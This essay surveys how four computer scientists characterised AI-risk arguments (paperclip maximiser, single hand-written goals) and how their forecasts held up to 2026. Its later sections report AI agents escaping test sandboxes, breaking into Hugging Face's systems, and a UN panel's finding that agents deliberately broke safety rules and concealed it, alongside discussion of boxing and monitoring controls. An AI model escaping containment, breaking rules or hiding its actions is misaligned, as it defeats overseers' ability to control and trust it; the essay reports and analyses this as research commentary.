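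The proponents' own reference works were a little more careful. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* acknowledges that programmers might give a safe AI the ability to infer human values instead of specifying them explicitly. It also replaces paperclips with more important goals, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or eliminating cancer, which a machine could do by instantly killing everybody. But each of these machines still has only one goal, so the page gives critics more examples of AI-risk arguments that assume a single goal.

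The table sorts the main texts by which claims they contain.

| Text | Literal instruction | Badly designed score | Single goal | Hand-written goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015 | Yes | No | No | No, covers learning systems too |
| Etzioni, 2017 lecture | Yes | No | No | Nearly, in one remark |
| Brooks, 2017 | No | Yes | Only in the quotation from Russell | Partly: humans set the goals |
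| Bostrom's paperclip example | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the 2003 version |
| Russell, 2014 | As a comparison | Yes | No | "Presumably" |
| Russell for Edge, 2015 | No | Yes | In the paperclip example | Describes it and objects to it |
| Dafoe and Russell, 2016 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the paperclip example contains both assumptions without qualification, and it is the best-known text in the table.

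### Repeating the argument or narrowing it

Someone defending the four could argue that they added nothing. Bostrom had described well-meaning programmers making a mistake in designing a goal system more than ten years before Dietterich and Horvitz wrote about bad instructions. Russell compared the danger to the sorcerer's apprentice in November 2014, and Dietterich and Horvitz published their first version the following January. Their October Viewpoint described such scenarios as having "appeared recently in the press", and its list of references begins with Bostrom's book. Brooks reproduced Russell's sentence word for word. On this account, the proponents chose a story about a programming mistake because it was easy to tell, and computer scientists responded to that story.

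The opposing case is that the four left out the general argument that the paperclip machine illustrated. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) argued that AIs would wipe people out because this is the most effective way to satisfy "almost any possible goal function". If that is true, safe goals are rare, and rewording a bad instruction usually produces another dangerous machine. Bostrom had also allowed in 2012 that a machine might inherit its motives from a copied human brain, in which case no programmer would have chosen them.

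The four men's accounts leave out most of this. Dietterich and Horvitz's Viewpoint does not discuss why machines with very different goals would all gather resources or resist being switched off, although both had commented on a paper that did. Etzioni answered the fear that a machine would develop a will of its own. Brooks quoted the illustration but left out Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value. A reader who knew the argument only from these texts could reasonably conclude that the danger comes from carelessly worded orders and that better wording would remove it. That reader might then think the argument obsolete after encountering a language model that nobody had ordered to make anything.

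Each case is partly right. The proponents' texts assume a single goal, specified by a human, more often than those of the four do. Dietterich and Horvitz covered more kinds of machine than the paperclip story did, because they discussed systems that learn from data. But the four narrowed the reasoning by dropping the claim that nearly any goal would be dangerous, which left the argument resting on the example alone. If they contributed to the charge, they did so mainly by leaving out that claim.

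How much the omission matters depends on whether the general claim is true, which is still disputed. *Godseed*, published in February 2014, rejected the claim and said that people worried about AI had blown an article by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro out of proportion. Omohundro had argued in the article that an innocent-looking goal would give rise to harmful drives. If *Godseed* is right, leaving out the general claim was no great loss. But critics would then be wrong to attack AI-risk arguments for assuming a particular goal, since the weak point would be the step from a goal to the drives.

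### Why the field kept its distance

In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016), a computer scientist at Duke University, gave a firsthand account of how AI researchers received Bostrom's ideas at that year's AAAI conference in Phoenix, where Bostrom was the most controversial speaker in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he did not deserve. Others called for open-mindedness but, as far as Conitzer saw, did not endorse his ideas. Conitzer assumed that most researchers shrugged and went back to work.

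Conitzer found the explanation in the field's history. Early programs in the 1950s did things few people had expected, and researchers promised far more. When methods that had worked on small examples failed on real problems, funders withdrew and AI acquired a bad name among academics. This happened more than once. Researchers learned to avoid anything that looked like hype or lay outside science, and many of those who worked on machine learning no longer wanted to be called AI researchers. Researchers were also used to leaving philosophy alone. Conitzer admitted that his own introductory course, like most, briefly covered whether a computer can understand anything and then moved on to programs that play Connect Four.

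Experience had also taught AI researchers to discount breakthroughs. They had once treated beating the best human at chess as a great test of AI, then passed it with specialized methods that were little use for anything else. After several such cases, they took each new success as a sign that the hard part must lie elsewhere. Conitzer saw a danger in this habit because the field's forecasts could be badly wrong even over a few years. Most researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning until a few stubborn people made it succeed.

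Two of the four, Etzioni and Dietterich, appear in Conitzer's account. On a panel after the talk, Etzioni got supportive laughs when he said the talk had been "blissfully devoid of any data", though he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Dietterich doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Conitzer also described the intelligence explosion as Bostrom's key concern, and hardly mentioned goals. The objections he recorded were about evidence and runaway self-improvement, and none was that Bostrom had assumed a machine with one hand-written goal. This suggests that the charge was not yet the field's standard reply, or at least not the one that came to mind in the room.

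Conitzer's account may also explain why the specification reading appealed to computer scientists. They could reproduce a badly worded order or a badly chosen score in a laboratory, measure the damage and publish a fix, and a field that had learned to distrust speculation would naturally prefer such problems. Conitzer himself did not make this argument. He wrote that researchers were more comfortable with concrete problems, such as autonomous weapons and unemployment, and he thought that work on how present-day AI should make ethical decisions could make some immediate progress.

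Conitzer was not a neutral witness, since he held one of the Future of Life Institute grants that Musk had funded and thanked Dietterich for comments on earlier versions of the essay. But he reported criticism of Bostrom fairly. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi compared the talk to everyone responding to Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA by immediately discussing how people might abuse it. Conitzer called this an excellent point, but used it to argue that if some of today's worries will prove unfounded, there must also be risks that nobody yet appreciates.

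### Who cited whom

The four and their opponents read one another closely. On 14 November 2014, Russell objected to Brooks by name, writing that people may discover how to do something within hours of calling it impossible, not centuries later as Brooks suggested. Both men and the psychologist Steven Pinker contributed to the online discussion around Edge's *The Myth Of AI*. The discussion started from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's argument that the danger in a killer drone is the drone, whoever or whatever directs it. The critics among them thus shared an audience and an opponent, and could have arrived at similar objections independently.

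Brooks and Etzioni drew on each other explicitly. In 2017, Brooks praised Etzioni's article on regulation and asked why people kept making the mistaken predictions that "Oren Etzioni, I, and others" had to push back on. A month later, Etzioni told an audience in New Jersey Brooks's joke that anyone worried about the Terminator should just close the door. He also cited Horvitz, who liked to say that the absence of AI was already killing people, for instance through hospital errors that software could catch. In these passages the men shared reassurance and reminders of AI's benefits, but they didn't offer a theory of what AI-risk arguments assume about goals.

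Later writers who cite the four take other things from them. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a paper advising teachers, mentions a 2015 talk in which Dietterich argued against fully autonomous AI systems, and refers to Conitzer on why practitioners do not worry. It judges a superintelligence catastrophe improbable but the stakes extremely high. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018) quotes the example of the car and the airport, together with the line about failing to instruct the system, and places it among stories of genies, golems, wish-granting fish and deals with the devil. It concludes from these that no system can do what people want unless it knows what kinds of things they want and what their words mean. This documents Dietterich and Horvitz's influence, specifically through their example of an instruction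 taken literally.

Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), written when fears about AI had returned to the newspapers, cites Brooks for the view that people will see existential dangers coming and have time to change course. That view was his answer to the idea of a sudden takeover and is unrelated to how a machine gets its goals.

The writers who do attack or restate the programmed goal point to other sources. In a letter that appeared on Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker objected that nobody would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips. He was answering Russell, apparently the same Edge piece that Brooks had quoted, and he named none of the four. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses a scenario in which "we program a superintelligent AI" to produce paperclips, and credits it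 to Bostrom. The paper argues against both a single goal and a complete hand-written one. It holds that no physical computer could work through enough possibilities to specify a complete utility function, and it prefers the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because people could reach the specification reading by themselves. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, come closer to Dietterich and Horvitz than any of the critics do. They work on requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is supposed to do, and they recognized the fear of superintelligence as a problem from their own field. Their abstract begins with Hawking's warning and the story of King Midas, whose wish was not precise enough, and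 does not mention any of the four. They called for a major effort to work out people's wishes and needs with regard to a superintelligence, which they thought might require new theory, and they did not use the comparison to dismiss the fear.

Some versions of the charge are older than the four men's replies, and by 2019 it had appeared in several places. *Godseed* came out nine months before Brooks told people to relax. It listed the idea that an AI must be an autonomous agent as a tacit assumption, and answered that people would program AI systems to do whatever task they needed. Etzioni made much the same argument in December. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of such objections, lists in its references the July 2013 essay *Four Arguments Against AI Risk* and Loosemore's 2014 paper, which doubted that anyone would build a machine around one statement of its goal.

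The citations suggest that Brooks and Etzioni reinforced each other, and that later writers borrowed the airport car from Dietterich and Horvitz and the promise of ample warning from Brooks. The critics who wrote about a single programmed goal were answering Bostrom or Russell. Brooks had many readers, so a critic may have absorbed his version without citing him. But the edited essay that MIT Technology Review printed left out the passage about Russell's paperclips, the only one in which any of the four had presented a single goal to the public.

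## How have the four researchers' predictions and views held up since 2017?

Most of what the four researchers said about AI's weaknesses was true at the time. But machines overcame those weaknesses in reading, reasoning and programming much sooner than the articles' reassuring tone suggested. The forecasts about robots and cars have held up better, and Brooks has publicly graded his own every year since 2018.

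### Reading, reasoning and code

In 2014 Etzioni wrote that software could not read elementary school textbooks or pass a fourth-grade science test. This is no longer true. Models now score above human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). In his 2017 lecture, Etzioni said that AlphaGo could not play poker, explain its moves or cross the street, and language models in 2026 can do the first two.

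Dietterich and Horvitz remarked in 2015 that the field had made little progress toward general intelligence. That was fair then, but it no longer fits. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who chaired the latest panel of the One Hundred Year Study, said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools have gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

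Brooks made the most specific claim, writing in 2017 that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming course. The Decoder reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix reported bugs in real software projects, have since climbed from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent. A student with one month's training could not attempt most of those tasks.

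Brooks has accepted part of this. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that coding assistants had made "real progress", though he called programming a narrow field. He still thinks a language model produces something that sounds like an answer, which is different from an accurate answer. When he first used ChatGPT, to help adapt a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to Apple's M1 chips, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions in Apple's software. The names looked right, but the functions did not exist.

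Brooks's objection is a sound warning about reliability, but it doesn't support the comparison with the student, who also gets function names wrong. Brooks could reply that the machine still doesn't "understand", a verb he listed in 2017 among those that mean far less when people apply them to machines. But if no performance counts as understanding, nobody could ever have checked his claim.

He had used the comparison to argue that programs were a long way from improving their own code, the scenario in his case B, the singularity. The comparison's failure therefore weakens his answer to fears of runaway self-improvement more than his answer to fears about badly chosen goals.

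It is too early to judge Etzioni's forecast that superintelligence is more than 25 years away. None of the 80 Fellows who answered his 2016 poll expected it within ten years, and no machine met Bostrom's definition when that period ended in March 2026. The period chosen by the six who answered 10 to 25 years ends in 2041. Etzioni had talked of decades or centuries. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the One Hundred Year Study's panel found few people had predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about centuries.

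### Wrong about dates, or wrong about causes?

These failed predictions were about what machines can do and when. The specification reading is mostly about why machines do harm, and a machine that arrives earlier than expected can still have bad instructions. Dietterich and Horvitz's airport car needs a penalty for hitting pedestrians however capable it is. They also warned that a system need not be intelligent to cause a disaster. General-purpose AI came sooner than their remark implied, but that doesn't weaken their explanation of the danger.

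The reassurance is now much weaker. Muehlhauser and Bostrom had said that safety research might take several decades. If it takes thirty years from 2015, it will finish in 2045, which is comfortably early if superintelligence arrives in 2116 but four years too late if it arrives in 2041. Anyone who thought the problem was real but distant, as many of the researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have done, now has to reconsider how much time is left.

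The early arrival of capable models counts against Etzioni's and Brooks's timelines. It also made it possible to test their explanations, which relied on what machines didn't know, and the behavior of Mythos 5 counts against both explanations.

### Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year, but for many he predicted only that they would happen no earlier than a certain year. The table lists six predictions about robots, cars and AI, with the results Brooks reported in the January scorecard and in a summer follow-up, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

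| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Position by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had something very like this in San Francisco by January 2025, with remote staff to help the cars |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Five cities in 2025, with a promise of ten in 2026 |
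| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | None |
| Robots in use that carry a package from a van into a house | No earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |

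Brooks said in January that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic. He compares well with other forecasters. He had collected twenty predictions that executives made around 2017 about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

Brooks may deserve a slightly lower mark because a prediction that something will happen no earlier than a given year is correct even if it happens decades later or never. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027, and he counts that as correct. The forecast was right but not close, since their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent.

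He was also generous in scoring his prediction about the next big thing. He had predicted that it would go beyond deep learning and that researchers had already published papers on it. As he points out, the key paper on the design behind today's language models came out in 2017. But he also explains in his scorecard that these models are deep learning networks with many more layers. He got the date right, and he admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

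His clearest miss was on taxis. By his own account, Waymo was running a service in San Francisco that looks and feels like the one he had predicted, eight years before the earliest date he had given. He put it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but still depend on people the public doesn't see, though that distinction may not matter to passengers.

Economists would care how much human help Waymo's cars need, and so would anyone relying on the cars in an emergency. Brooks describes three groups of people who support the service. Customer agents take reports from passengers, remote staff give instructions to cars that get stuck, and casual workers shut doors that passengers have left open. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help. Brooks thinks they need it every few miles, but he is not a neutral observer. He runs a robot company, Robust.AI,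 and contrasts its machines, which work without remote operators, with Waymo's cars.

Brooks's own experience provides some evidence. In November 2025 an empty Waymo came down the steep street where he lives while a delivery truck was unloading a pallet whose nine-foot load stuck out past the side of the truck. The car tried three times to squeeze through, and each time Brooks walked at it until it backed up. He wrote that a human driver would have understood the scene and turned around. He inferred that a remote worker eventually steered the car back up the hill. One incident is weak evidence of how often such things happen, but Etzioni attributed this kind of failure to missing common sense.

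### When the machines all ask for help at once

A failure on 20 December 2025 bears on the remedy that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed. A power cut across San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the company's explanation, which Brooks reproduces, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars filled some intersections.

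Dietterich and Horvitz wanted machines to ask for directions when they were unsure. These cars did, and their requests helped block the streets. Dietterich's experiments with letters of the alphabet had suggested that a cautious system would ask far too often. A power cut makes this worse because every car meets the same unfamiliar situation at once. If each request takes a worker 30 seconds, one worker can answer 120 an hour, and a thousand cars that each ask ten times an hour need more than 80 workers.

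Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could "navigate more decisively", which meant checking with people less often. This may be the right decision for traffic lights, but it also shows the commercial pressure on any safeguard that requires a machine to stop and check with a person.

### Slow hardware and fast software

Brooks's general claim that physical machines take decades to deploy has held up. A self-driving van drove on a German freeway in 1987, and 39 years later driverless taxis serve a small number of American cities. An August 2025 estimate put Waymo's fleet at about 1,800 cars in five of them. On 19 May 2026, Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents. Brooks doubts that the company can go from ten cities to fifty in a year, and its published plans do not promise this.

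War may be an exception. Smith's summary of the One Hundred Year Study lists military AI as having moved from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". Brooks set military robots aside in 2017 as a separate subject, but Etzioni cited weapons that kill without human approval as an example of autonomy being more dangerous than intelligence, and that concern has held up well.

The slow pace of hardware change reassures people less than it did in 2017. Brooks had called the paperclip machine a fantasy because people would have to rewire the factories. But the worst accidents with AI agents in 2026 happened in software, where an agent can break into another company's computers without any change to physical equipment. Brooks had acknowledged that a company can release a new version of its software every hour.

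### Did milder machines come first?

Brooks also predicted that dangerous machines would not take people by surprise, because less capable and merely annoying ones would come first. The order of events so far supports him. The boat that went in circles in 2016 hurt nobody, the agents that deleted files and attacked software projects ten years later did limited damage, and nobody has yet encountered a machine that can subvert a society.

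He expected people to use the intervening time to adjust both the machines and the world around them, but the evidence for this is much less favorable. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, studied the case and announced its findings on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, had doubted a decade earlier that machine intelligence could leap ahead suddenly. He said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that permit it, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system.

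The panel's first explanation was that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, the kind of engineering failure Dietterich and Horvitz had warned about. Its second was that the way developers now train agents can leave them with goals of their own and a willingness to break safety rules deliberately and cover it up. Etzioni had not expected machines to form such goals, and his calculator comparison does not account for the deliberate rule-breaking or the concealment.

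The panel presented the training explanation as the more serious concern but did not claim to have settled the matter. It said that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control such agents. It declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take its uncertainty as a sign that the machines will stay controllable. Brooks's reassurance depends on people learning from weak machines how to handle strong ones. People learn less from agents that conceal their actions, which was the point of Bostrom's story about the driverless trucks.

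Some of the public discussion has returned to the arguments of 2014. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. It objected that the word "rogue" makes agents sound human, which suits headlines but hides the important issues. Brooks and Etzioni had made the same complaint about malevolent machines. The complaint is fair, but people can reject the idea of an evil machine and still be alarmed. The article's own headline adds that researchers are increasingly concerned and want AI development to slow down.

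In his 2015 answer to the intelligence explosion, Dietterich thought it would be easy to limit what a system can reach during testing, but OpenAI's agents escaped while being tested. His principle that people must understand such systems before trusting them with resources still looks sensible, but his confidence that people would follow it looks misplaced.

Brooks has moved some way toward the view that controlling AI takes hard work. In 2017 he pointed out that people managed horses without any theorems. In March 2025 he predicted that over the next decade companies would surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", most of it not yet invented. In January 2026 he called this "where the real action is now" and wrote that boxing the models in improves them, while more training does not necessarily do so. He had seen a company that sells such controls advertising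 on San Francisco buses.

He still doesn't say that these models might pursue the wrong goal. He wants the box because they invent legal citations and make other confident mistakes. The UN panel asks the harder question of whether today's safeguards will hold against agents clever enough to look for ways around them. The same question applies to Etzioni's guardian programs, since he required only that a guardian be too capable for the other system to outwit. That requirement becomes harder to meet as agents improve.

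### Horvitz and the statement on extinction

Horvitz's public position has changed more than Brooks's. As Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Horvitz signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls on the world to give the danger that AI could wipe out humanity the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Russell also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig, who had both answered the poll that Etzioni used to argue that experts saw no threat.

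In 2015 Horvitz said that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. That does not strictly contradict his signing the 2023 statement, since signing did not require him to say how likely extinction is, and people give priority to preventing nuclear war without expecting one. He had also written in 2014 that anxieties about control deserved attention even if they turned out to be unwarranted. But the open letter he signed in 2015 asked for research on making AI do what people want, whereas the 2023 statement names extinction, and he would have had little reason to sign it if he thought that danger fanciful.

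By June 2026 Horvitz was stressing urgency. According to PCWPlus' Hungarian article *A Microsoft is látja, hogy képtelenek vagyunk lépést tartani az AI-jal*, he and Robert West, of the Swiss technical university EPFL, argued that people have a limited time to understand, at least partly, how AI works before it is too late. The article's headline warns that the gate is closing, but that wording is the editors', and the BBC's 2015 coverage showed how far a headline about Horvitz can stray. His 2009 Asilomar panel had favored the same kind of research but saw no hurry.

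### The hundred-year study in 2026

The program that Horvitz founded published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. A standing committee, chaired by Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, recruits a new panel every five years to answer the same questions, according to the program's site, AI100. The report's conclusions are therefore the panel's, not Horvitz's. The 12 members this time included Norvig and Toby Walsh, who had criticized Etzioni's poll.

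One of the report's 12 main findings is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while older ethical concerns need more attention than ever. Dietterich and Horvitz had made nearly the same comparison to science fiction in January 2015 to play down doomsday scenarios, but dropped it by October. The panel also named cybersecurity as a major area of risk, both because people can misuse AI and because powerful systems might cause harm on their own. Cyberattacks were one of the five risks in the 2015 Viewpoint, although Dietterich and Horvitz mostly had in mind attacks on AI systems.

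The panel's findings on the pace of progress give some support to both sides of the old argument. It found that scaling, or building AI with ever more computing power and data, produced the main advances of the past five years and is now running into shortages of both. Brooks had warned in 2017 that exponential growth can stop suddenly. But the panel did not conclude that progress will stop. According to Constantin, it expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. The panel wrote that if the present pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.
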